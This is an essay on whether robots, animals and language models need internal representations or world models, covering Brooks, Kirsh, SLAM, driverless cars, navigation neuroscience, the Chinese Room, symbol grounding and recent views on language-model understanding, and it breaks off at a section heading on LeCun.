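Here θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, ω the speed of the engine, n the gearing between engine and spindle, g the acceleration due to gravity, l the length of the arms and r the friction at the hinges. The spinning throws the balls outwards, while gravity pulls them down and friction slows them. When the arms are steady, the left side and the friction term are both zero, which leaves cos θ = g / (l(nω)²). With arms half a metre long and a spindle turning once a second (6.28 radians a second), the angle is about 60 degrees, and at 1.1 turns a second it is about 66. A second equation describes the engine, whose speed depends on the throttle and therefore on θ.

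Van Gelder denied that the angle of the arms represents the speed of the engine. The two equations explain what the governor does, and he thought talk of representation added nothing to them. In addition, the angle matches the speed only when both are steady. Otherwise each is continuously changing the other, and he thought this relationship was too subtle to describe as one thing standing in for another.

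Another philosopher, William Bechtel, replied in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998) by asking why Watt put the arms there. The speed of a flywheel cannot open or shut a valve directly, so the arms convert it into an angle that the valve can use. The angle therefore carries information about the speed, and that is why the valve responds to it.

Bechtel seems right if a representation is something that carries information, is used for that information, and can be wrong. The arm angle controls the throttle, since clamping the arms at 60 degrees would hold the throttle in place however fast the engine ran. The mismatch between angle and speed that van Gelder pointed out also supports Bechtel, because it shows how the angle can be wrong. If the load suddenly drops, the engine speeds up before the heavy balls have time to rise, and the valve is briefly set for a slower engine.

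Bechtel wins only a small point, however, because the governor cannot represent any speed other than the engine's current one, or combine the angle of its arms with anything else to form a description. Van Gelder's more interesting claim was that cognition is a process of continuous mutual adjustment rather than a series of separate steps. Someone could accept this and still agree with Bechtel that the arms represent the engine's speed.

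### What concepts add

Kirsh wanted to argue about concepts because he thought they affected what an agent could do. An agent with the concept of red grasps that both apples and paint can be red, and can combine red with its other concepts, even to think of things that do not exist. Kirsh did not insist that such an agent must have sentence-like symbols inside it, since some other design might give it the same abilities.

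Kirsh restated Brooks's challenge by asking whether 97 per cent of human activity is free of concepts and run by mechanisms that we share with insects. He took this seriously, and his analysis of the jigsaw puzzle is as good a case for Brooks's side as Brooks made himself. A player needs a trained eye but hardly needs to reason. The player does not have to think ahead, because putting one piece in the right place never stops another from fitting. The player does not have to memorise whole shapes either. If five pieces look as if they might fit a gap, trying one draws attention to the corner that matters.

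Simple mechanisms may be enough for pouring and stirring tea, but someone making it for visitors has to work out how many people are coming and whether there are enough cups and biscuits. Where to put a plate on the tray depends on how many things are still to go on, how well they stack, and how steady the load must be on the way to the parlour. Looking more closely at the plate will not settle where it should go. Kirsh thought that looking was also not enough whenever a task depends on what other people will do, on dangers still out of sight, or on advice. For example, someone who hears that a friend has broken his legs will expect to see crutches, and so can recognise him from a distance.

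Kirsh argued that perception needs stored information too. A robot without a plan can often correct a mistake by going back the way it came, but it then has to recognise from behind the things it first saw from the front. A snapshot would show them from the wrong side, so the robot needs a record that does not depend on its viewpoint. It could leave markers along its route, but it could not put them everywhere. Kirsh thought that some of what perception requires is not conceptual. To pick up an oddly shaped object, an agent has to estimate its centre of mass and find places where fingers can press against each other. These estimates are representations, but the agent does not think with them. The alternative, a table listing a grasp for every shape, would be enormous because weight, hardness and smoothness also matter.

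The argument about learning starts from a robot that finds drink cans by looking for a red streak and a shiny circle. The robot has learned nothing that would help it with a coffee cup. A can and a cup differ in almost every detail of this kind and are alike only under a more abstract description, as things of a size and shape to grasp. If the robot cannot form that description, its programmers have to add another layer for cups.

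To show that control can require representation, Kirsh imagined asking a household robot for a midnight snack. The simplest robot would open the refrigerator and let its strongest drive, such as hunger or thirst, choose from what is there. But Kirsh would trade a nasty breakfast for a voucher for a five-course lunch, and to do so he has to compare the food in front of him with food that is not there. Robots also need to recover from failure. A radio repairer whose usual fixes have not worked will reason about what could be causing the fault, whereas a robot that falls back on a simpler behaviour has only a few things to try.

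Many of these arguments rest on the claim that it is hard to see how a robot could manage without concepts. Brooks could answer that it had also been hard to see how a robot could fetch a can from an office without a map. He also maintained that Toto had goals, made plans and formed expectations without any symbols. But Toto's goals were places on its map, and it went to whichever was nearest, which is simpler than choosing the voucher.

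Brooks's other answer was that consulting an organised memory takes too long for most actions. Kirsh admitted that nobody could settle this without measuring how long a particular creature takes, but he had a good counterexample. People composing a sentence choose among dozens of words in a few hundred milliseconds, and it is hard to believe that they do it without concepts.

Kirsh replied that the 97 per cent figure depends on how you count abilities. Walking and avoiding obstacles take up much of the day, but language and culture have created a vast number of distinct things to do. Language also offers another explanation for the dates Brooks had relied on. Once people could pass on what they had learned, their skills could grow much faster than genes allow. Reasoning may have developed quickly for this reason, rather than because it was easy once perception and movement were in place.

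### Representation-hungry tasks

Most of Kirsh's examples involve something that is not there to be sensed. In *Doing without representing?* (1994), the philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio turned this into a general criterion. They called a problem representation-hungry if it involves things that are absent, non-existent or merely possible, or if the agent must respond to a property with no simple physical mark. Value is one such property, since a stamp, a violin and a signed cheque can all be valuable but do not look alike.

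A small robot can steer towards a lamp using two light sensors, each wired to the wheel on the opposite side. If the lamp is on its left, the left sensor receives more light, the right wheel turns faster, and the robot swings left towards the lamp. If someone moves the lamp, the robot turns again. The robot needs nothing inside it to stand in for the lamp, because the lamp keeps supplying the signal.

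Now suppose the lamp goes off and, a minute later, the robot has to go to where the lamp was. The room is dark, so the sensors give the same reading whether the lamp stood in the left corner or the right. The robot has to do different things in the two cases, so something other than its present input must differ between them. That could be an internal switch that the lamp set earlier. The switch would meet all the conditions for a representation, because it carries information about where the lamp was, the robot steers by it, and it will be wrong if somebody moved the lamp in the dark.

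An opponent could reply that the switch need not be inside the robot. The robot could turn to face the lamp while it is lit, stay in that position, and drive straight ahead when the minute is up. Herbert used the position of its fingers similarly. This is a good reply for one lamp and one minute, but it is much less promising if the robot has to work out which of three routes would be quickest if a door were locked, because it cannot point its body at a situation that has never occurred. Other opponents accept that something inside the agent must differ but call it a mere after-effect of the past, like a footprint. But unlike a footprint, the switch steers the robot.

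The criterion also explains why the governor is such weak evidence about thinking. The governor's task is not representation-hungry, because the flywheel never stops turning the spindle. Clark later used the criterion to predict that as tasks become "more concerned with the distal, abstract and non-existent", researchers will find more evidence of internal representations and inner models (quoted in Jordanous, 2020, *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*). Brooks expected his approach to reach such tasks without the kind of model a reasoning program could manipulate, so experiments could settle their disagreement.

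### A robot without a body

Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed in *Intelligence without Robots* (1993) that researchers should study complete agents in real environments, but argued that robotics is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for this. He counted operating systems and databases as real environments because other people use and change them without consulting the agent, and nobody designed them to make the agent's task easy. He added that experiments in software are cheaper and avoid problems of perception and movement, which he considered difficult but peripheral.

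Etzioni's group built a software robot, or softbot, called Rodney for the UNIX operating system. *Building Softbots for UNIX* (Etzioni, Lesh and Segal, 1994) describes Rodney's effectors as commands that change things, such as the one that compresses a file, and its sensors as commands that report things, such as the one that lists a directory. A user could ask Rodney to compress, at midnight, every file larger than ten megabytes that nobody had modified for over a week. Unlike a "Brooksian Creature", Rodney had explicit goals, a planner and a central store of beliefs. Müller's claim that softbots share the robots' lack of models and central control is therefore not true of Rodney.

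Rodney still faced many of the conditions that had led Brooks to give up world models. It could never have a complete list of the files it could reach, and its information went out of date as people logged in or deleted things. Its designers kept a world model but allowed it to be incomplete. Rodney could mark a statement as true, false or unknown, and it carried out some steps while still planning to get information it needed.

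Etzioni and colleagues also had to distinguish between finding out that something is true and making it true. Suppose Rodney's goal is to find the file called "core-dump" in order to delete it. An ordinary planner might satisfy this goal by renaming a file that contains someone's paper to "core-dump". They therefore labelled some goals as ones that Rodney must achieve by looking, without changing the facts in question.

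Brooks had already granted part of Etzioni's case in *New Approaches to Robotics*, where he used an airline reservation system as an example of situated software. One of his two reasons for wanting a body as well was that a physical robot prevents researchers from fooling themselves about what perception will deliver. This matters less for an agent that works only with files. Rodney's designers never claimed that it could see, and when it lists a directory, it receives exact names that people have already chosen.

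The other reason was that an agent that does not keep perceiving and acting in the world has only "random symbols". Rodney is a partial counterexample. It could open, move or delete a file, so the file's name was connected to the file at least as directly as Herbert's signals were connected to a can. But one of Rodney's tasks was to watch an electronic market and display any notice containing the word "bicycle", and it could do this although it had never perceived or acted on a bicycle.

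## What did later robots and studies of animals show?

Brooks left it to experiments to show whether his approach could explain all of intelligence, and he expected that researchers would one day be able to judge which approach had done better. Much of the evidence since then comes from navigation, which could have supported either side. An agent heading for a place it cannot sense faces what Clark and Toribio call a representation-hungry problem, yet insects find their way home with tiny brains.

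### Toto's map

An early test case was Toto, a robot from Brooks's own laboratory with a ring of sonars and a compass. Matarić (1990) described it in *A Distributed Model for Mobile Robot Environment-Learning and Navigation*. Toto's lowest layer was a set of reflex-like rules that kept it moving along walls and furniture. The second layer detected landmarks, such as a straight wall or a corridor. The third layer was the map, which consisted of identical small networks of finite state machines, all initially blank. When the second layer detected a new landmark with enough confidence, a blank network assigned itself to that landmark and linked to the networks for the landmarks next to it.

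These networks also tracked Toto's position. They sent their neighbours predictions of which landmark should come next, then compared those predictions with what the second layer detected and with a rough estimate of position based on the compass.

To send Toto somewhere, a higher layer "excited" the network for the destination, and the excitation spread along the links, adding up distances as it went. Suppose four landmarks, A, B, C and D, form a loop, with 3 metres from A to B, 5 from B to C, 4 from C to D and 7 from D back to A. Toto is at A and has to reach D. The excitation reaches A's network with a total of 12 metres by way of B and C and 7 metres by the direct link, so Toto takes the direct link. From B, the totals would be 9 metres through C and 10 through A, so Toto would go through C. No part of the program holds the whole route, and the network for each landmark along the way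 gives Toto its next direction.

*Integration of Representation Into Goal-Driven Behavior-Based Robots* reports that Matarić tested Toto in a cluttered office for two months, in more than forty trials. A marker on the robot's base drew its path on the floor.

Brooks could claim Toto as a success because it had no central store and no symbols for a reasoning program to rearrange. As Matarić (1992) put it, the design "removes the distinction between the control program and the map". But Toto supports Brooks's critics at least as well. The links between its networks matched the layout of the office, Toto steered by them, and it would have gone wrong if someone had blocked a corridor. Toto therefore had a world model in the minimal sense, and because it compared routes before setting off, it also did a little of what the stronger sense requires. Brooks replied that robots need maps only sometimes,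 and Herbert had come home without one. But Connell had written Herbert's rules for a single destination, and Toto could go to any landmark it had found.

### Building a map while using it

Many roboticists returned to maps without adopting Toto's design. They mainly used simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), a family of methods that goes back to 1986. A robot using SLAM builds a map of an unfamiliar place while working out its own position on that map.

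The robot first estimates how far it has moved, for example from how much its wheels have turned. Small errors in this estimate add up. *Past, Present, and Future of Simultaneous Localization And Mapping* (Cadena, Carlone and colleagues, 2016) notes that they make the estimate unusable after a few metres. The robot also measures where the landmarks around it are and adds them to the map relative to its estimated position. When it returns to a landmark it has already mapped, it can compare the landmark's position on the map with where it now appears to be. Roboticists call this a loop closure. The program then revises the robot's whole path and the position of every landmark so that all the measurements fit together as well as possible.

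In mathematical terms, let X be the robot's path together with the positions of the landmarks, and let Z be all the measurements. The program looks for the X with the highest probability given Z. By Bayes' theorem, this is the X that maximises

p(Z | X) p(X)

where p(X) expresses anything already known about the path and the landmarks. If the measurement errors follow a bell curve and nothing is known beforehand, the best X is the one with the smallest sum of squared errors, with more weight on the more reliable measurements.

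Suppose a robot drives to the end of a corridor and back. Its wheels record 10 metres out and 9.4 metres back, which would leave it 0.6 metres short of its starting point. But its camera shows it is on the doormat where it started. If the camera is much more reliable than the wheels, the program puts the robot back at its starting point on the map and splits the 0.6 metres equally between the two journeys. Each becomes 9.7 metres, so the far end of the corridor moves 30 centimetres.

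The robot has corrected its record of the far end of the corridor by looking at a doormat. A robot that used the world as its own model would have no such record to correct. SLAM also handles errors better than Shakey's method did. Shakey's list recorded each statement as true, whereas a SLAM program treats every position as an estimate with some error and keeps revising it.

By 2016 the best methods using cameras and motion sensors drifted by less than half a metre per 100 metres travelled. Cadena and colleagues therefore asked whether robots still needed SLAM. They argued that robots did, because to a robot without loop closures the world is an endless corridor. It could circle a building without registering that it was back where it had started, and so it would miss shortcuts. A map also helps the robot to tell apart two places that look alike. Cadena and colleagues considered SLAM largely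 solved for a wheeled robot with a laser scanner on one floor of a building, but not for fast robots or for surroundings with a lot of movement. A recent textbook, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), still gives SLAM a central role in navigation.

### Driverless cars

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which had paid for the road-following vehicles of the 1980s, later held races for driverless cars. The 2004 race covered 142 miles of desert trails, and every car failed within the first few miles. In 2005 four robots completed a 132-mile course within the time limit, and Stanford University's car Stanley won. The 2007 race took place in a mock city, where eleven robots shared the roads with about three dozen ordinary vehicles. Carnegie Mellon's car Boss came first and Stanford's Junior came second.

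These cars did not need full SLAM, because DARPA gave the teams a map of the roads. In *Toward Robotic Cars*, Sebastian Thrun of the Stanford team explains that Stanley and Junior used this map, but their satellite and motion sensors could get their position wrong by a metre or more. Junior therefore used its lasers to find lane markings and adjusted its estimated position until the markings lined up with the map. In one example, this reduced the error to a few centimetres.

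Both cars also made their own maps of nearby obstacles and planned with them. Stanley compared many possible paths for the stretch of road ahead and picked one with a low risk of collision. Junior also calculated the expected driving time to its destination from every point on the road map. This was the sense-model-plan-act design that Brooks had rejected. But the cars responded to new sensor data in about 0.3 seconds, while the robots he complained about had taken one to five minutes.

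Junior also had a simple way to remove outdated obstacles from its map, such as a parked car that had since driven off. Montemerlo, Becker and colleagues (2008), in *Junior*, describe a program that assumed the space between Junior and the nearest thing its lasers detected was empty, and erased any obstacle recorded there. It left the map unchanged behind that thing, where the lasers could not reach. Junior thus used the world as its own model wherever its lasers reached, and relied on the stored map elsewhere. Its builders knew of no occasion during the race when it hit an obstacle.

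Some features of the reactive designs survived in these cars. Many modules ran in parallel without waiting for one another, and simple controllers steered, correcting any drift from the planned path. If Junior got stuck, a finite state machine gradually allowed it more unusual manoeuvres, such as a five-point turn at a blocked road. But the controllers depended on a planner to choose the path, whereas Allen's avoid layer had been useful on its own.

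The vehicles of the 1980s worked without a model because they only had to stay on the road. Junior had to choose a route and drive among other cars, so its builders used maps at every stage except the last.

### Vacuum cleaners

The reactive approach did better in the home. Brooks co-founded iRobot, which launched the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, in 2002. One of the Roomba's designers explains in Nautilus' *Don't Fear the Robot* that he builds robots out of behaviours because such programs are fast and run on cheap hardware. The Roomba couldn't clean in parallel lines because it couldn't track its position. Around 2000, the equipment to do so would have added more than $1,000 to its cost. Instead, as New Atlas describes, it moved in spirals, or drove straight until it hit something and then set off at a random angle. iRobot sold over 14 million Roombas in the decade to 2015, according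 to *Roomba 980 robot smarter, yet still dumb enough to bash into walls* (Leswing, 2015).

In September 2015 iRobot announced the Roomba 980, which used a camera and SLAM to make a map as it cleaned, and moved in parallel lines. MIT Technology Review (2015) said that earlier Roombas' method had got the job done but was hardly efficient or intelligent. The title of Leswing's review suggests that the new model still ran into walls.

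Vacuuming suits a reactive robot unusually well. A robot that wanders for long enough will cover most of the floor, and cleaning the same spot twice does no harm. A map saves time because the robot can tell where it has not yet been. iRobot's designers left the map out because of the price of sensors. The Roomba's sales therefore show that a robot can be useful without a map, but not that it works better without one.

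### Place cells, grid cells and ants on stilts

In an interview that Jordanous quotes, Brooks also argued that an insect cannot be doing complex symbolic mathematics, because it can navigate with only a hundred thousand neurons. Biologists have since learned a lot about what animals do instead.

In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported that some neurons in a rat's hippocampus, a region deep in the brain, fire when the rat is in a particular place. Different neurons, now called place cells, respond to different places, so a researcher who records enough of them can tell where the rat is. In 2005 May-Britt and Edvard Moser's laboratory described grid cells in a neighbouring region. Each grid cell fires at many places, which form a regular pattern of triangles across the floor. The pattern persists in the dark, and many researchers think grid cells help an animal track its position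 from its own movements.

These recordings show that the cells carry information about place, but not that the animal uses it. In 2020, Nick Robinson and colleagues tested whether mice use this information. The mice ran along a virtual corridor and licked a spout at one point for a reward. When the researchers used light to activate the place cells that normally fire at that point while the mice were elsewhere, the mice licked as if they had arrived.

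Mammals, then, have something like a map, but it does not control everything they do. In an experiment published in 1996, Mark Packard and James McGaugh trained rats to find food in one arm of a cross-shaped maze, always starting from the same place, and then started them from the opposite side. After about a week of training, most rats went to where the food had been, but after about two weeks, most made their usual turn, which now took them to the wrong arm. When the researchers injected a local anaesthetic into the caudate nucleus, a region involved in habits, the well-trained rats went to the right place again. The rats had kept their knowledge of the place but had stopped relying on it. This fits Agre and Chapman's view that familiar activity relies on routine, though these rats had used a map before they came to rely on the routine.

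Desert ants can find their way home with much less than a map. An ant wanders in search of food and then runs almost straight back to its nest. It does this by path integration, adding up the direction and distance of each part of the outward journey. If an ant walks 30 metres north and then 40 metres east, the nest is 50 metres away, 53 degrees west of due south. The ant can keep this distance and direction up to date without remembering the route.

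Matthias Wittlinger and colleagues showed in 2006 that the ant's measure of distance can be wrong. They let ants walk 10 metres to a feeder, then glued stilts to the legs of some and shortened the legs of others. On the way home, the ants on stilts took longer strides and began searching for the nest after about 15 metres. The ants with shortened legs began searching after about 6 metres. The ants evidently relied on something like a count of their steps.

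The ant's running total is a representation because it carries information about where the nest is, guides the ant and can be wrong. It needs no symbols, so Brooks may well have been right about those. But it is only a direction and a distance, and contains no information about what lies between the ant and the nest. Biologists still disagree about whether ants and bees also have maps. It is hard to tell what an insect remembers because it can also steer by landmarks, the sky or smells.

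### Maps in the memory of blind agents

Researchers can remove these other cues from an artificial agent. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained neural networks to navigate simulated copies of real houses without sight, touch or hearing. At each of up to 2,000 steps, the agent received only its position and heading relative to its starting point, and the position of its goal. It could then move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. The network had a general-purpose memory, a long list of numbers that it updated at every step. The training rewarded it for approaching and reaching the goal, and neither the training nor the network's design required a map.

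In houses it had never been in, the blind agent reached its goal 95.1 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent for an agent with a depth camera. On an efficiency scale where 100 means always taking the shortest path, the blind agent scored 62.9 and the sighted one 83. For comparison, the researchers programmed an agent to head for the goal and follow any wall it hit, and gave it a hint about which way round was better. It always reached the goal, but its efficiency was only 46.

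Without memory, the blind agent almost never reached its destination. Its performance improved as its memory covered more steps, up to about a thousand, or 89 metres of travel. A probe could also detect from the memory, with 98 per cent accuracy, whether the agent had just bumped into something, although the agent had no collision sensor.

To find out what else the memory held, Wijmans and colleagues copied it from an agent that had reached its goal into a second blind agent, which then set out from the same starting point for the same goal. The second agent cut out the first one's detours and had an efficiency of 85. Second agents that began with a blank memory also did better than the first agent, so the copied memory explains only part of the improvement. It added 13 points to their score. It helped just as much when the second agent had to travel from the goal back to the start, and that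 agent sometimes took shortcuts through places the first had never visited.

The researchers also trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from the memory. They scored each drawn plan against the real one by dividing the area open in both by the area open in at least one. The average score was 32.5 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent when the memory came from an untrained network taken along the same path.

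The floor plans show that the information is in the memory, but the transplant is better evidence because it shows that an agent can use the memory to get around. However, the memory is not a complete map. The agent tended to forget its detours, which partly explains why the second agent did not repeat them. The agent also received its exact position at every step, which an ant has to work out.

When the researchers tried to draw floor plans from the memory of agents with a depth camera, they found no conclusive evidence of a map. They suggested that sighted agents can succeed with simpler strategies. Brooks would have predicted this, since an agent that can see its surroundings has less need to remember them. But the sighted agents may have had a map that the researchers failed to find, or may have stored spatial information in some other form.

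### Learned navigation and learned prediction

Later work extended these results to agents that can see. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, trained agents to survive in a simulated landscape of 96 by 96 squares. The agents could see only 9 by 11 squares at a time, and had to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators. In each new landscape they first explored in widening loops and then returned directly to places where they had found food. Agents without memory did much worse.

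Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe this as planning-like behaviour without an explicit world model, meaning that they had not built one in. The agents may still have learned one. The researchers had also trained some of the agents to report their own position. Agents without this training did worse in large landscapes but not in small ones, which suggests that keeping track of position matters more over longer distances.

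Robots that learn to navigate without a built-in map still have trouble with spatial memory, the main problem that *Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory for Long-Range Mapless Navigation via End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tries to solve. *From reactive to cognitive* (2025) finds structured spatial memory "largely absent" from current agents and adds a store of landmarks and routes for the agent to consult. *A Reinforcement Learning-Based Model for Mapping and Goal-Directed Navigation* (2026) imitates the hippocampus. Its agent wanders while artificial place cells form, then chooses each move by simulating one step in every direction and comparing the predicted rewards.

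Robots that handle objects have developed along similar lines. Some use a single network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements, with no hand-built map. In 2025, the company Physical Intelligence demonstrated such a system, π0.5, which tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. The company trained it on about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots doing housework in roughly a hundred homes, and on a much larger amount of other data. The network first produces a short phrase for the next step, such as picking up a plate, and then the movements to carry it out.

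V-JEPA 2, which Meta released the same year as part of Yann LeCun's research programme, plans with a predictive model instead. It learned from more than a million hours of video to predict missing parts of a scene, and then from less than 62 hours of robot recordings to predict how a scene changes when a robot arm moves. Given a picture of the goal, it simulates many sequences of movements. The arm makes the first movement of the best sequence, then the system observes the scene again and replans. In two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data, it picked up objects and put them in the right place in 65 to 80 per cent of attempts. Planning each movement took about 16 seconds, which is far too slow for a robot that has to avoid people.

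## How did the question move to language models, and who took which side?

Shakey, Herbert and Junior all sensed the things they dealt with, however crudely. A language model trained only on text senses nothing, which raises the question of whether its internal states can be about anything except text. That doubt hardly arises for a robot steering around a chair. Philosophers were arguing over a version of it in 1980, long before any machine could write a convincing paragraph.

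### Searle's Chinese Room

The philosopher John Searle wrote *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) in response to programs that answered questions about short stories. Roger Schank's group at Yale had given these programs "scripts" of what normally happens in places such as restaurants. If a story said that a customer's hamburger arrived burnt and he stormed out without paying, a program could answer that he had not eaten it, although the story never said so. Some researchers concluded that the programs understood the stories.

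Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined doing the program's job by hand. He sits in a locked room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in sheets of Chinese characters, and the rulebook tells him which characters to pass back, describing them only by their shapes. He doesn't know that the sheets contain stories and questions, or that he is passing back answers. If the rulebook is good enough, a Chinese speaker outside will think someone in the room understands Chinese. Yet Searle does not understand a word, and he argued that a computer running the same program wouldn't either, because it has nothing he lacks.

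Searle later reduced the argument to three premises: programs manipulate symbols by their shape alone, minds have thoughts that are about things, and manipulating symbols by shape is not enough to produce such thoughts. It follows that running a program is not enough to produce a mind, which contradicts Newell and Simon's claim that a symbol system has sufficient means for general intelligence. The argument depends mostly on the last premise, which he intended the room to make obvious.

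Many critics replied that Searle is only one part of the system, like a computer's processor, and that the system as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But this answer assumes that he would know about any understanding in his head, and someone who believes the program understands has no reason to accept that.

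Other critics proposed putting the computer inside a robot, so that cameras and arms would connect its symbols to things. Searle replied that the camera would only send more symbols into the room. He could be moving the robot's arm towards a hamburger without knowing about either. But the proposal at least changes what causes the symbols, which has been the main concern of people who worry about language models.

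Searle was asking about understanding, which he thought depended on the causal powers of brains. Whether the system has representations is a narrower question. To answer questions about the hamburger, Searle would probably have to follow rules for recording whether the customer had eaten it. That record could carry information, affect the answers and be wrong, even if Searle didn't know what it was about.

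### Harnad's dictionary

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad made the worry more precise in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). Suppose you had to learn Chinese as your first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each string of characters you looked up would be defined by other strings, which you would then have to look up too. A person who already speaks a language might decipher it, as scholars have done with ancient scripts, but someone with no language would go from string to string without learning what any of them meant.

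In Harnad's account, only some words need their own connection to the world. A learner could get "horse" and "stripes" from experience, by storing sensory images and learning to detect the features that all horses share. Someone could then explain that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and the learner would recognise the first zebra they met. Harnad suggested that neural networks could learn the feature detectors, and that symbols built on top of them could be combined to define new words.

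In the same year, in the paper that described the robot Allen, Brooks proposed that an intelligent system must have its representations grounded in the physical world, which he called the physical grounding hypothesis. He and Harnad agreed that a machine needed sensors. Harnad thought sensors were needed to give symbols meaning, whereas Brooks thought a robot with good sensors would have little use for symbols.

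Harnad's proposal leaves open how many words need direct grounding and whether the learner has to do the sensing itself. Many current chatbots accept images as well as text, which gives them some of what he asked for. A model trained on text alone has to rely on what people sensed and wrote down.

### The octopus and the parrot

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied these arguments to language models in their 2020 paper on natural language understanding, *Climbing towards NLU*. In their thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself.

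The octopus can handle small talk. When the islander describes a coconut catapult she has built, it can send the kind of praise that has followed similar messages. But when a bear attacks her and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to send because it does not know what bears and sticks are.

The story relies on Bender and Koller's definition of meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which can be written as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*). For example, the expression "It's cold in here" might be paired with the intent to have someone close the window. Intents concern things outside language, such as windows. Training text contains many examples of *e* but none of *i*, so Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on text cannot learn the pairs.

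The conclusion follows only if the expressions contain too little evidence about the intents. But what people write depends on what they intend and what the world is like. A large collection of messages about cold rooms will also mention windows, draughts and heating bills, in patterns that depend on how rooms work. Bender and Koller accepted that some text contains more than form in their sense. Computer code, for instance, often comes with tests that specify the correct output for a given input, and Bender and Koller allowed that a learner could get some meaning from these. The training text for language models includes a lot of code.

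The bear has also become a poor example. Bender and Koller gave a similar plea for help to GPT-2, a language model released the year before, and its continuations were no help. Current chatbots give sensible advice. This does not refute the argument, because the octopus had overheard only two people's chat, while a modern model has been trained on a lot of text about bears. Still, if the octopus's failure to help was evidence that it lacked meaning, the chatbots' success is some evidence that they have it.

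Bender wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) with Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Most of the paper concerns problems with ever larger models, such as the energy they use and the prejudices they absorb from unvetted text. It also gave sceptics their best-known phrase, "stochastic parrot", for a system that stitches together pieces of language according to how likely they are to combine, "without any reference to meaning". Bender and her colleagues argued that the result seems coherent because readers habitually imagine a speaker with something to communicate. Brooks had given much the same warning about people who watched Herbert and thought it had a map.

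The phrase is wrong if taken literally. Millière and Buckner report that language models memorise some passages word for word but also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. The better version of the sceptical view is that models succeed when a task is close enough to their training examples and become unreliable when it is not.

### Two replies about meaning

One reply is that words don't need direct links to things to have meaning. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022) draw on the theory that a concept gets its meaning from its role among other concepts. "Justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are both meaningful, though nobody can point to a perpetual motion machine. People understand the phrase through its relations to energy, friction and failed inventors. They use these relations when they write, so a model could learn them from text.

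Millière and Buckner discuss several problems with this theory. If the whole network of concepts determines each meaning, then changing one belief seems to change the meaning of every word. Ned Block, the philosopher who developed the version Piantadosi and Hill rely on, also counted connections to perception and action among the roles, and a text-only model has neither in any straightforward sense. Statistical relations between words might also only imitate the inferential relations the theory requires.

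The other reply accepts that words refer to things but denies that the speaker needs any contact with those things. The philosopher Saul Kripke pointed out that someone who knows only that Richard Feynman was some physicist can still talk about Feynman, because that person got the name through a chain of speakers going back to people who knew him. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024) argue that a language model's words could refer in the same way, provided the model counts as part of the community of speakers.

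Kripke also required each speaker to intend to use the name as others had used it, and it isn't clear that a language model can intend anything. According to Millière and Buckner, some philosophers answer that the model's design serves in place of an intention, because developers build it to continue existing patterns of use, while others drop the requirement. The case is harder when a model makes a picture out of keyboard characters and then invents a name for part of it. No chain of earlier speakers leads to that part, so the model cannot have inherited the name's reference. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald suggest that the model may have intentions of its own, if attributing them best explains what it does.

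These replies differ in what they require of a model's internal states. The words in a printed encyclopedia refer to things even though the encyclopedia has no internal states that guide its behaviour. Mandelkern and Linzen could therefore be right about reference even if language models have no world model. Piantadosi and Hill's argument requires the model's internal organisation to match the relations among concepts, and researchers can look for that match.

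### Hinton, Sutskever and Olah

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks that language models understand what they say. When people call these models glorified autocomplete, he replies that a system has to understand a sentence to predict its next word really well. In one of his examples, he told GPT-4 that some rooms in his house are blue, some white and some yellow, and that yellow paint fades to white within a year. He then asked what he should do if he wants all the rooms to be white in two years. GPT-4's answer was to repaint the blue rooms, with the explanation that he could leave the yellow ones alone.

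Hinton's view is much older than chatbots. In 1986 he trained a small network on two family trees of twelve people each, one English and one Italian. He gave it a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "has aunt", and trained it to name the right relative. In the version he published with David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams, the network learned 100 of the 104 such facts in the trees and then got the remaining four right. Nobody had programmed in generations or branches of the family, but some of the network's internal units came to encode a person's generation, and others the person's branch. A year later, Brooks said he had no hope of seeing this kind of representation arise spontaneously.

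Ilya Sutskever, Hinton's former student and a co-founder of OpenAI, has made the most direct case for a world model. In a 2023 conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, he said that a network that learns the statistics of text well enough forms a representation of the process that produced it, including people and the world they live in. He asked Huang to imagine a detective novel that stops just before the detective names the culprit, where a reader must have followed the plot to predict the name.

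This is a good reason to expect training to push a network towards a world model, but it does not show how close the network gets to one. A reader might guess the culprit without following the plot, just by knowing that it is rarely the most obvious suspect. Sutskever does not think current models have fully developed a world model. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that they generalise dramatically worse than people do.

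Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, has spent most of his career studying how neural networks work internally. In *Zoom In* (2020), he and his colleagues argued that people can understand the features in a network's activity and the circuits formed by the connections between them. In a network that classified photographs, for example, they found a unit that responded to cars and traced it to earlier units that responded to windows, car bodies and wheels. Olah claims that networks contain meaningful representations and that we can find them. This claim is narrower than Hinton's or Sutskever's, and it does not commit him to the view that all intelligence needs a world model. His group at Anthropic has since extended this research to language models.

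### LeCun

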